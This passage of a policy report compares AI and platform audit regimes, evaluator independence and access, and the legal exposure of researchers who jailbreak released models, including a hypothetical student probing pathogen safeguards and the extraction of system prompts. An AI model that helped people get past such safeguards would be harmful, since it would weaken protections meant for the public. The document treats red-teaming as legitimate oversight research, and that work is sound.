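Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024, and all except Wikipedia had at least one negative finding, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, a year later, 19 services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat's was "positive with comments", and the pornography site Stripchat's was fully positive. Temu and XNXX.com were also due to publish but had not done so by December 2025. A third round of reports was out by December 1, 2026. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand.

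The auditors were satisfied with most of what they examined, though their overall opinions look harsh. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that carries out some of these audits, counted the opinions on individual duties and found that 72 percent were positive in the first round and 79 percent in the second. Negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 percent, and the rest were "positive with comments".

KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but the figures may overstate it. The three shares add up to 100 percent in each round, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. A company could therefore improve the totals without improving its conduct, by replacing a critical auditor with one who gives no opinion.

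#### How X changed its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, made such a change. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on a platform's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found basic gaps in X's work. For example, X said it had assessed certain data-related risks separately but could not produce the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the European Commission was already investigating it on the same subject.

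For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions in many such cases. Albert accepts that changing auditors is legal and can protect independence. Article 37 limits an auditor to ten years but does not stop a company from dropping a critical auditor after one.

As with X, Facebook's audit left some provisions without an opinion. In the first round, the accounting firm EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions, reasoning that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) argues that the law does not permit this. Article 37 lets auditors explain why they could not reach an opinion, but EY also said that Facebook had cooperated fully. EY could have reported what its own evidence showed and warned that the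 Commission might know more.

#### Checking companies against their own standards

Holznagel's most important criticism for frontier AI is that EY audited Meta using Meta's own definitions of the DSA's many vague terms, such as "timely" and "frequently". EY relied on these definitions because its contract with Meta said that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation. In one provision, Meta had defined "timely" as within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Meta met its own deadline, but not whether the deadline satisfies the law.

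The audit reports also show little testing by the auditors themselves. EY reported inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content. It gave no assurance about the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, although these choose what users see and are among the main sources of the risks the DSA is meant to address. Albert, who reviewed all 19 first-round reports, found that auditors mostly checked whether companies had documented a process for assessing risks. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) also found significant problems in how auditors verified the transparency practices of 19 services.

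FTI showed that auditors could do more. It ran readability tests on X's terms of service to judge whether the language was clear, and explained the benchmark it used. FTI also listed more failures than other auditors did, but Holznagel notes that X may have complied less than other platforms, so the longer list does not by itself prove that FTI's audit was better.

The DSA's auditors had some excuse, because the duties on systemic risk were new and had no settled benchmarks, and frontier auditors will have the same excuse. In Illinois, the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks, so an auditor could easily adopt the developer's reading of every vague promise. Most of the DSA's auditors did little testing even though they had a right to see data, enter premises and get answers to their questions. Stronger access rights in Illinois would therefore not make cautious auditors test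 more, though they would help determined ones.

If a frontier developer promises to run a named test before each release, an auditor in Illinois can check that much more easily than an auditor in the EU can check whether a platform met its general duty to assess systemic risks diligently. The EU has stronger enforcement. It can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, and an auditor's findings can support an investigation.

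The small number of companies and auditors could weaken or strengthen auditors' independence. Three accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. A firm that specialized in frontier AI might have only two or three sizable potential clients, so losing one over a harsh report would be very costly. But a developer that dismissed its auditor would have few replacements to choose from, and everyone in the field would notice.

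The DSA will soon provide more direct evidence. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties. The yearly audit will examine whether OpenAI meets its DSA duties for ChatGPT. This audit is separate from the model testing under the EU Code.

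### The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to undergo outside audits since 1996. Auditors visit three times a year to measure emissions and send their report to both the factory and the state regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

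But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one for comparison. The new system made four changes:

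1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant could not choose another.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the "back-checks".
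4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

#### Effects on reports and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants in the old system. The results for soot and dust from boilers show that auditors had been cheating, typically by reporting levels just below the legal limit. This made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

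| System | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Back-check readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms.

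About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly either, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and often remained above the limit.

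The size of the drop depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But they had good reason to think those readings were real, because the plants had a record of violations.

This is much stronger evidence than the studies of New York and the EU, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But the researchers tested the four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Auditors did report noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy payments began, which suggests these payments helped.

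#### Which parts could work for frontier AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat closely resembles the one in Illinois, where the developer will choose and pay its auditor, though the fee may not depend on the result. Gujarat's old system suggests that certification and frequent rotation do not solve this problem. An auditor who must leave after three years still needs other clients, and a reputation for leniency helps attract them.

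A central fund alone would not be enough either. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, since a plant that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one, no matter who pays. The shared fund for evaluators that Anthropic proposed in 2026 would therefore work better if someone other than the developer also assigned the evaluators.

Random assignment would be harder with so few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only four firms could audit a frontier developer, and two had recently advised it, the draw would be between the other two. A regulator could still choose the auditor itself, which would take the choice away from the developer and let the regulator match auditors' skills to the work.

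Back-checks would also need a different design. If there were ten large developers, repeating 20 percent of the audits would mean only two a year. Rechecking a sample of findings from every audit would be better. A second team could confirm that a promised test took place, or rerun it on a saved copy of the model.

However, two teams testing the same model are less likely to get similar results than two teams measuring the same chimney. In the earlier pathogen example, a biologist with a search tool found a danger that the standard test had missed. If auditors' pay depended on agreement with a second team, and that team used the standard test, the biologist would lose money for correctly reporting the danger. Until methods are more settled, accuracy payments should cover only facts that another team can reliably confirm, such as test scores and dates.

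Honest reports also changed behavior in Gujarat because plants risked serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants at least once. The penalties in Illinois are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue, so even a completely honest audit there may have less effect on the company's behavior.

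## Independence, competence and access compared across the laws

Seven American and European texts differ widely on who needs an outside evaluation, what it covers, who may do it, what evaluators may see, and what happens afterward.

| Text | Who needs a check | What outsiders examine | Who may do it | What they may see | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Compliance with the developer's main duties | Any "independent" auditor; state rules due a year later | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | Redacted report published; Attorney General can request the full one |
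| SB 53 (California, in force) | Nobody | Nothing required; large developers disclose any outside role | No rules | No rules | Penalties for false statements and broken promises |
| S10373 (New York, proposed) | Large developers | Compliance with the developer's framework; its redactions and public statements | Non-affiliates without financial stakes; accredited verifiers from 2029 | Unredacted documents; later state rules may add more | Verifier publishes a summary; state can inspect the full report |
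| EU Code (voluntary) | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with two exemptions | The model, for each systemic risk | Qualified evaluators not dependent on the company | The model, including the version with the fewest safeguards | AI Office gets the findings; company decides on release |
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Large developers | Compliance with the framework and disclosure rules | Competent auditors with no financial interest | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Summary and redacted report published |
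| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, enacted) | Nobody | A system's risks (SB 813); compliance controls (AB 1405) | Designated IVOs; registered auditors | No right of access | Audit report goes to the company; some audits count as evidence in court |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress, proposed) | Large and very large developers, as the bill defines them | Compliance with the framework; for very large developers, also whether precautions are adequate | Competent auditors; licensed IVOs | Records, staff and systems | Redacted reports published; emergency orders if danger is imminent |

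Under all seven laws, the developer picks its own evaluator. Only the EU Code requires outside evaluators to test the model, and only the FRONTIER Act would directly require them to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

### An invented evaluator

Suppose a nonprofit called Harrow tests models and audits AI companies, and has an income of $4 million a year. One developer gives it $300,000 in free model credits, somewhat less than METR used in six days at OpenAI. The developer also pays Harrow $200,000 a year for advice on protecting model weights from theft, and one of Harrow's researchers owns $40,000 of the developer's shares. The developer now wants to hire Harrow as its outside evaluator.

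Harrow qualifies under SB 53, which has no test of independence. The developer could name Harrow as a third-party evaluator in its transparency report, although saying Harrow has no ties to the developer might be a misleading statement. Harrow could probably also have served as an auditor under SB 1047, at least until the state issued its rules, because the bill required an "independent audit" without defining independence.

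The EU Code would probably let Harrow test the model. The advice brings in 5 percent of Harrow's income, so Harrow does not depend on that money to survive. The Code calls for companies to provide computing power for outside tests, so credits for the test should not count against Harrow. Credits that support the rest of its research are more of a problem, because if the developer withdrew them, Harrow might have to drop projects. The Code relies on conflict-of-interest policies to deal with the shares, and a sensible policy would keep the researcher who owns them off the project.

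It is unclear whether Harrow would pass in Illinois because the Act does not define "financial interest". If the term means ownership, Harrow passes, because the shares belong to an employee. If it also covers other business, the advice contract could disqualify Harrow. Either way, the audit report would have to list the shares if their owner worked on the audit. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit borrows the Illinois rules, so the same uncertainty applies there. New York's S10373 bars a "financial stake", which is also undefined but sounds more like ownership, so Harrow is more likely to pass. From 2029, the outcome would depend on New York's accreditation rules.

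California's AB 1405 is stricter, but whether it applies depends on the job. If the developer wants a compliance audit that covers the security of its model weights, Harrow cannot do it, because it would be reviewing controls it helped design. Harrow could audit other controls only if neither the advice contract nor the shares would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. If the developer only wants its model tested, Harrow normally does not have to register, and none of these rules apply. Under SB 813, Harrow could seek designation as an IVO if it could show that its financial ties did not affect its judgment, but the state has until 2028 to write the detailed criteria.

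Harrow would almost certainly not qualify as an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, which requires independence from the whole AI industry. Ending the advice contract and having the researcher sell the shares would remove the clearest objections. The credits would still need to comply with the Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest.

#### The wish to be invited back

Even without the contract and the shares, Harrow would want the developer to let it test the next model. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Her account is secondhand, but it fits METR's admission that worries about future invitations affected its report on OpenAI. None of the seven texts expressly treats the hope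 of future access as a conflict of interest.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies, would bar evaluators from having "other significant commercial business" with the company. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several evaluation groups. Under that rule, Harrow's eligibility would depend on whether 5 percent of its income is significant. The letter also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which would make it easier for an evaluator to risk losing access.

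The letter recommends the AEF-1 standard, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It gives the hypothetical example of a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and then evaluates the company while his sister offers him a job there. AB 1405's rules on recent employees and job offers would catch some of these conflicts, but they cover compliance audits, and the evaluators using AEF-1 mostly do other work.

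Better definitions would settle Harrow's case in Illinois, but they would not stop a developer from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding, on the grounds that companies now either test their own models or choose the outside assessor. Such a body would do the most good if it also assigned the evaluators, since auditors in Gujarat became much more honest when factories neither chose nor paid them.

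### Competence without an agreed standard

The competence rules differ partly because they cover different jobs. One applicant might be a large accounting firm with a single AI safety specialist on contract, and another might be a team of three biologists who designed a widely used test of whether models can help make pathogens.

The biologists should qualify under the EU Code for biological risk, since the Code lists designing a widely used evaluation method as an example of suitable experience, but the accounting firm probably would not. In Illinois, the accounting firm could more easily show competence because it knows how to audit controls and has experience contracting with a technical expert. The biologists might struggle to show that they can audit a company's compliance. S10373 would let a developer hire either one until 2029, then require accredited verifiers to have both kinds of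 expertise. SB 53 has no competence rule, and SB 1047 left competence requirements to later regulations.

Official approval should save developers and the public from making these judgments themselves, but the official making them needs criteria for assessing applicants. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act would have the state or federal government approve each IVO's methods. Registration under AB 1405 involves no such judgment. The wording of SB 813 leaves it unclear whether a group that only does testing, like the three biologists, can become an IVO in California. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued the same month he signed the law, describes IVOs as organizations that review AI models and systems for safety risks. That description supports admitting such groups, though an executive order cannot change the statute.

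Krywko reports that there is no accepted standard yet for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. The "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois Act give an auditor no way to determine whether two days is long enough to test a model for biological dangers. AEF-1 doesn't either, if it sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, as its full title describes. Independence, access and freedom to publish are worth standardizing, but they don't ensure that an evaluator tests a model well.

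The lack of standards is an old problem. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, concluded that independent evaluations presented as audits would need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that the wider business of checking AI systems was fragmented and mostly ad hoc. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators need, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. This work may eventually clarify what the Code means by "qualified".

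Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want accreditation to include endorsements for particular specialties. That would suit frontier AI better than a single license, because an expert in biology may not be competent to check network security.

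The missing standard matters most for IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, because they would have to judge whether a company's tests were good enough, not just whether the company ran them.

### What different kinds of access can reveal

SB 1047, the Illinois Act and, in its early years, S10373 would give auditors mainly documents. With good documents, auditors can find a skipped test, a pass mark that the company changed after the results came in, or a public claim that contradicts internal records. They can also tell that the company failed to look for an obvious danger, but they can't determine from the documents whether the danger exists.

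SB 53 guarantees outside evaluators no more access than any customer has to a released model. Suppose a released model refuses 95 of 100 questions about pathogens. An evaluator learns that the safeguards stopped most of the questions, but not how many the model could answer correctly without them. A failure of the filter might do little harm if a version without safeguards answers 10 of the 100 correctly, but the public depends heavily on the filter if that version answers 80 correctly. The EU Code's right to test the version with the fewest safeguards is therefore more valuable than a right to thousands of pages of documents, at least for measuring what a model can do.

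In its comments on the draft California Report, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) cites a paper in which Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous evaluators also need information about how the company trained and deployed the model. For example, an evaluator who knows the training data can check whether the model had already seen the test questions.

Staff can explain things that evaluators can't learn from the model or the documents, such as why the company chose a particular pass mark and whether anyone objected. The FRONTIER Act would give both its auditors and its IVOs access to staff and systems. Access to systems probably includes versions of a model without safeguards, but the EU Code is clearer because it explicitly mentions such versions. The best statute would combine the Code's wording on models with the FRONTIER Act's wording on staff. The Evaluator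 Forum's letter calls for far more access than any of the seven texts guarantees. Under its proposal, evaluators inside a company would have the same access as its highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. The EU Code relies on companies' promises not to store or analyze outside evaluators' tests, but a technical barrier would be stronger. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this to matter most in cybersecurity tests and in evaluations by government bodies, where the questions may be dangerous or secret.

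#### Who removes passages from the report

Developers make most of the redactions under these laws, which differ mainly in who can check them. In Illinois, only the next year's auditor can. Under the EU Code, the AI Office can. Under S10373, the verifier would check the redactions and also write the public summary.

The FRONTIER Act handles its IVO reports best of the seven, because the Under Secretary sees the full report and can review disputed redactions. The Evaluator Forum's signatories also want a time limit on redaction, so that a company cannot suppress a report by taking months to redact it. The 30-day publication deadlines in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act largely achieve this.

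### Whether to require audits before the profession is ready

Legislators disagree about whether to require outside checks now or wait for standards and qualified evaluators. California chose to wait in 2025, when it dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, and again in September 2026, when it regulated evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. Illinois set a date for outside checks to become mandatory. The argument for waiting is that a weak audit may be worse than none if it falsely reassures people, while the argument for acting now is that few people will train for a profession with no guaranteed work.

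#### How many evaluators there are

A reliable count of people qualified to evaluate frontier models is hard to find. CalMatters reported in October that more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed the Evaluator Forum's letter, but many signatories are professors or heads of policy groups who may never have evaluated a frontier model. Other figures are too broad. For example, the European think tank interface cited an estimate that AI assurance could be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030, but that estimate covers far more than frontier models and doesn't measure how many people can test one for biological risk.

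METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic took a little over half a year of one person's time. If ten developers each needed a review of similar depth every year for each of the four risks that the EU Code names, the 40 reviews would take roughly 22 people working full time. Two reviews a year, as often as the FRONTIER Act's IVOs would report, would take about 43. These are small numbers for an industry this rich, but a cybersecurity specialist cannot fill in for a biologist, and METR's staff already had years of relevant experience. Maurice Chiodo's rule that an audit team should match every role on the development team would push the figure much higher.

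Auditors are less scarce for compliance audits. Accounting firms took on most of the EU's platform audits as soon as the law required them, but did little testing of their own. A mandate can therefore quickly produce auditors who lack the expertise that legislators had in mind.

If governments wait, the voluntary market may not grow fast enough. Companies have been free to buy outside checks for years, yet the Ada Lovelace Institute still found mostly ad hoc work in 2025. The think tank interface suggests that governments use competitions, grants and other funding to build capacity while demand grows, and also expand their own testing bodies. Public money would help with the shortage of specialists, whereas a deadline or a delay alone would not.

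#### The Center's conditions

In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology set out eight factors it considers necessary for effective third-party assessment. It warned that a badly built system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

Changing an audit's start date does little to prevent missed risks. The Illinois audit would check whether a company kept its own promises, so a dangerous model could pass even if audits began in 2032 instead of 2028. A later start would help only if legislators used the time to set minimum requirements for the tests, as S10456 would let New York do.

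California's slower approach has the advantage of covering neglected harms. SB 813 and AB 1405 apply to AI in general, including systems used in hospitals and hiring, while the Illinois and federal audits concern catastrophic risk. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center, and her coauthors note that most industry proposals are just as narrow, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). They also warn of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competition. The Illinois and federal texts reduce that danger by setting high revenue and spending thresholds, which exempt small companies from audits.

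Delaying a mandate protects companies because nobody has to check their claims, but a premature mandate could also protect them if a clean report from a weak auditor satisfies customers and regulators. Bogen argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Her point applies to most of the seven texts, which require publication but do not require companies to fix problems.

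#### California's attempt to do both

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405 and convened experts to recommend further changes. The resulting report, published on November 18, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of the seven texts requires outside testing during training. Saxena (2026) reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that, five days after the report was published, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office.

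The public would probably welcome mandatory testing of advanced models. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, about three in four Californians said government should require it. But public support does not ensure that there are people able to do the testing, and a law passed in 30 days could repeat SB 1047's mistake of requiring audits before the rules for them existed.

The legislature could avoid that by introducing the duties in stages. Developers could immediately disclose their evaluators' pay, access and freedom to publish, since disclosure doesn't require a new profession. Compliance audits could follow within a year or so, because competent firms can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Judgments about whether a model's safeguards are adequate should wait until the state has designated enough specialists. The law should also set a firm date, which the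 FRONTIER Act lacks, for a public body to take over this work if there are still too few private evaluators.

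## Legal protection and liability of evaluators

An evaluator hired by a developer has permission to test the model and a contract setting out what each side may do. The evaluator's main legal risks are breaching confidentiality and being sued over a mistake. A researcher who tests a released model uninvited usually has only a customer account, under terms that may forbid the test. The researcher risks losing the account and, less probably, being sued or prosecuted for hacking.

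### Testing a released model without consent

Suppose a graduate student pays for a chatbot and spends a week trying to get past its safeguards against helping people make pathogens. The student wants to warn the company and publish the result, but has probably been breaking the company's rules since the first attempt.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that in early 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers prohibited much independent evaluation of their models. The terms let developers close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or even sue. The paper also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether its image generator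 plagiarized. Midjourney also added a threat of legal action to its terms. Southen opened two more accounts, which Midjourney also banned, but he finished the project.

A ban can disrupt a professional researcher's other projects, because they may depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose less sensitive topics or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do such research, so it cannot show how many others were deterred from doing it. Researchers can avoid bans by downloading a model and running it themselves, but then they learn little about the safeguards around products that run only on a developer's servers.

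#### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access allowed. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. It is unsettled how the law applies to someone who only types unusual prompts into a chatbot.

In May 2022 the U.S. Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, sets three conditions: the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Looking for flaws to extort money does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime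 specialists before bringing any charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

The student would have a good case, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens resembles a security control. A colleague who tests whether the chatbot gives women worse medical advice would have a weaker one, since discrimination is not obviously a security flaw. But both benefit from another part of the policy, which states that violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough, by itself, to justify federal charges. This narrows the gap in protection for research outside security, at least while the researcher's account remains open. After a ban, the company could argue that the researcher has no authorization, and the policy directs prosecutors to focus on cases of that kind.

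The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can replace it without asking Congress, as it did with its 2014 policy. It also does not stop a company from suing, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) notes.

HackerOne, which runs programs that connect companies with outside security researchers, asked the U.S. Department of Justice to protect good-faith AI testing explicitly in its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024). Later that year, the department's Criminal Division announced that it would update its guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities to take account of AI research, according to a department readout. It is unclear whether the update appeared. Even if it did, guidance on reporting flaws would give researchers less protection than a charging policy, which instructs prosecutors.

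#### Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

Section 1201 prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2024 a group of researchers and the Hacking Policy Council sought an exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Librarian refused it on the Register's recommendation, but mostly for reasons that favor researchers.

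In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register concluded that the law probably does not cover the testing the researchers described. A technical measure controls access if users must supply something, such as a password, to get in. Safety filters and training to refuse do not have such a requirement, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets past them. As far as the Register could tell, the system processes a "jailbreak" prompt, which is worded to get around a model's safeguards, like any other prompt. Someone who opens a new account after a ban does not break the login system, because the new login is valid.

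The Register also found no good evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. One group of researchers had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, but the group did not mention fear of section 1201. She also noted that Longpre and colleagues gave no specific example of research that the law had stopped. She was right that an exemption would not have prevented the suspensions, since companies would still have controlled their own servers. But her demand for examples was hard to meet, because people who decide against a project rarely leave a record of it.

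NTIA, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with her on new accounts and rate limits but not on all jailbreaks. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would violate section 1201. Courts do not have to follow either view.

| What the researcher does | Company's terms | Federal charges under the CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries jailbreak prompts on an open account | Often a breach; the company may close the account | A breach of terms alone does not justify charges | Probably does not apply, though NTIA would make an exception for extracting a system prompt |
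| Opens a new account after a ban | Probably a breach | Unclear, because the company may say it has withdrawn authorization | Probably does not apply |
| Spaces out requests to stay within a rate limit | Usually allowed | Very unlikely | Probably does not apply |
| Breaks into the login system | A breach | Possible, unless the work is good-faith security research | Could apply |

In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes the Register's reasoning because researchers can cite it in reply to legal threats. But it notes that research outside security still has no exemption if it involves breaking encryption or similar protections.

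In the current round, the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue. The Office has also grouped requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on December 7, 2026. Its overview does not list all ten classes, so it is unclear whether any covers AI testing. New exemptions would not take effect until October 2027.

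### The proposed safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two voluntary commitments to people who test released models in good faith. One is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue. The developer would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms that prohibit the test. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

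The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, and restore accounts it closed by mistake. It would also run a research access program with independent review of proposals, and could not limit research merely because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would have to:

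- test only the systems that the policy covers
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it, and delete their copies

The 90 days is much longer than the 30 business days the EU Code normally allows. The most important condition is that the developer could not have the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

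#### The objection about misuse

Developers prohibit these tests partly to stop criminals, who could claim to be researchers if a safe harbor existed. According to the paper, protection would depend on people's conduct rather than on whether they called themselves researchers. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it, and a researcher might have to justify their conduct in court.

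That answer works well for the legal safe harbor but less well for the technical one. The threat of a lawsuit over terms of service is unlikely to stop someone who is planning mass murder, so a developer that gives up that threat loses little protection. Closing an account, however, can stop an attacker. If a model has already explained how to make a pathogen, a finding of bad faith a month later comes too late to keep that information from the attacker.

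The paper's better proposal is to review some researchers before they begin. Universities, nonprofits or a government program would approve them, issue traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The paper acknowledges that a developer could choose only a few partners or exclude its critics, and suggests that a national research program help choose the partners. Approval in advance seems worth the delay for tests of biological or cyber risks, but a fair appeal after a suspension should be enough for a test of biased medical advice.

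Developers cannot promise immunity from criminal law. Asking an image generator for some kinds of pictures can be a crime even if the purpose is to test its filter, so researchers who run such tests would need the government to grant them legal protection.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) extended the proposal with standard forms for reporting flaws and shared arrangements for passing reports to every company that a flaw might affect. These would help when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, since a researcher might otherwise have to report it to each company separately.

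### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

When the 2024 proposal appeared, several developers already had safe harbors for conventional security research, such as finding ways to break into other people's accounts. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the scope was somewhat unclear. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith. More than 350 AI researchers called for a safe harbor that year, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*.

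In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer of foundation models yet offered comprehensive protection. Several of these researchers had also written the original proposal, so they were judging the companies against their own standard.

In January 2026 HackerOne published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of protections for companies to adopt. CyberScoop reports that it covers AI safety and unintended behavior as well as conventional security. The standard saves each company from drafting its own policy, but it protects researchers only if the company they are testing has adopted it. It is unclear which frontier developers have. Under HackerOne's older security policy, both sides in a dispute about good faith should look to common best practices in security research, according to its *Safe Harbor*.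 That is fairer than leaving the decision to the company, but AI testing has fewer settled practices to consult.

Signatories of the EU Code have also promised not to retaliate against evaluators they admit for testing after release. This promise probably does not help a student with an ordinary account.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no safe harbor for people who test models without the developer's invitation. A statute could protect these testers at every company, and courts rather than developers would decide who had acted in good faith. It could still let companies suspend an account during an investigation, provided they had to restore it if the research met the safe harbor's conditions.

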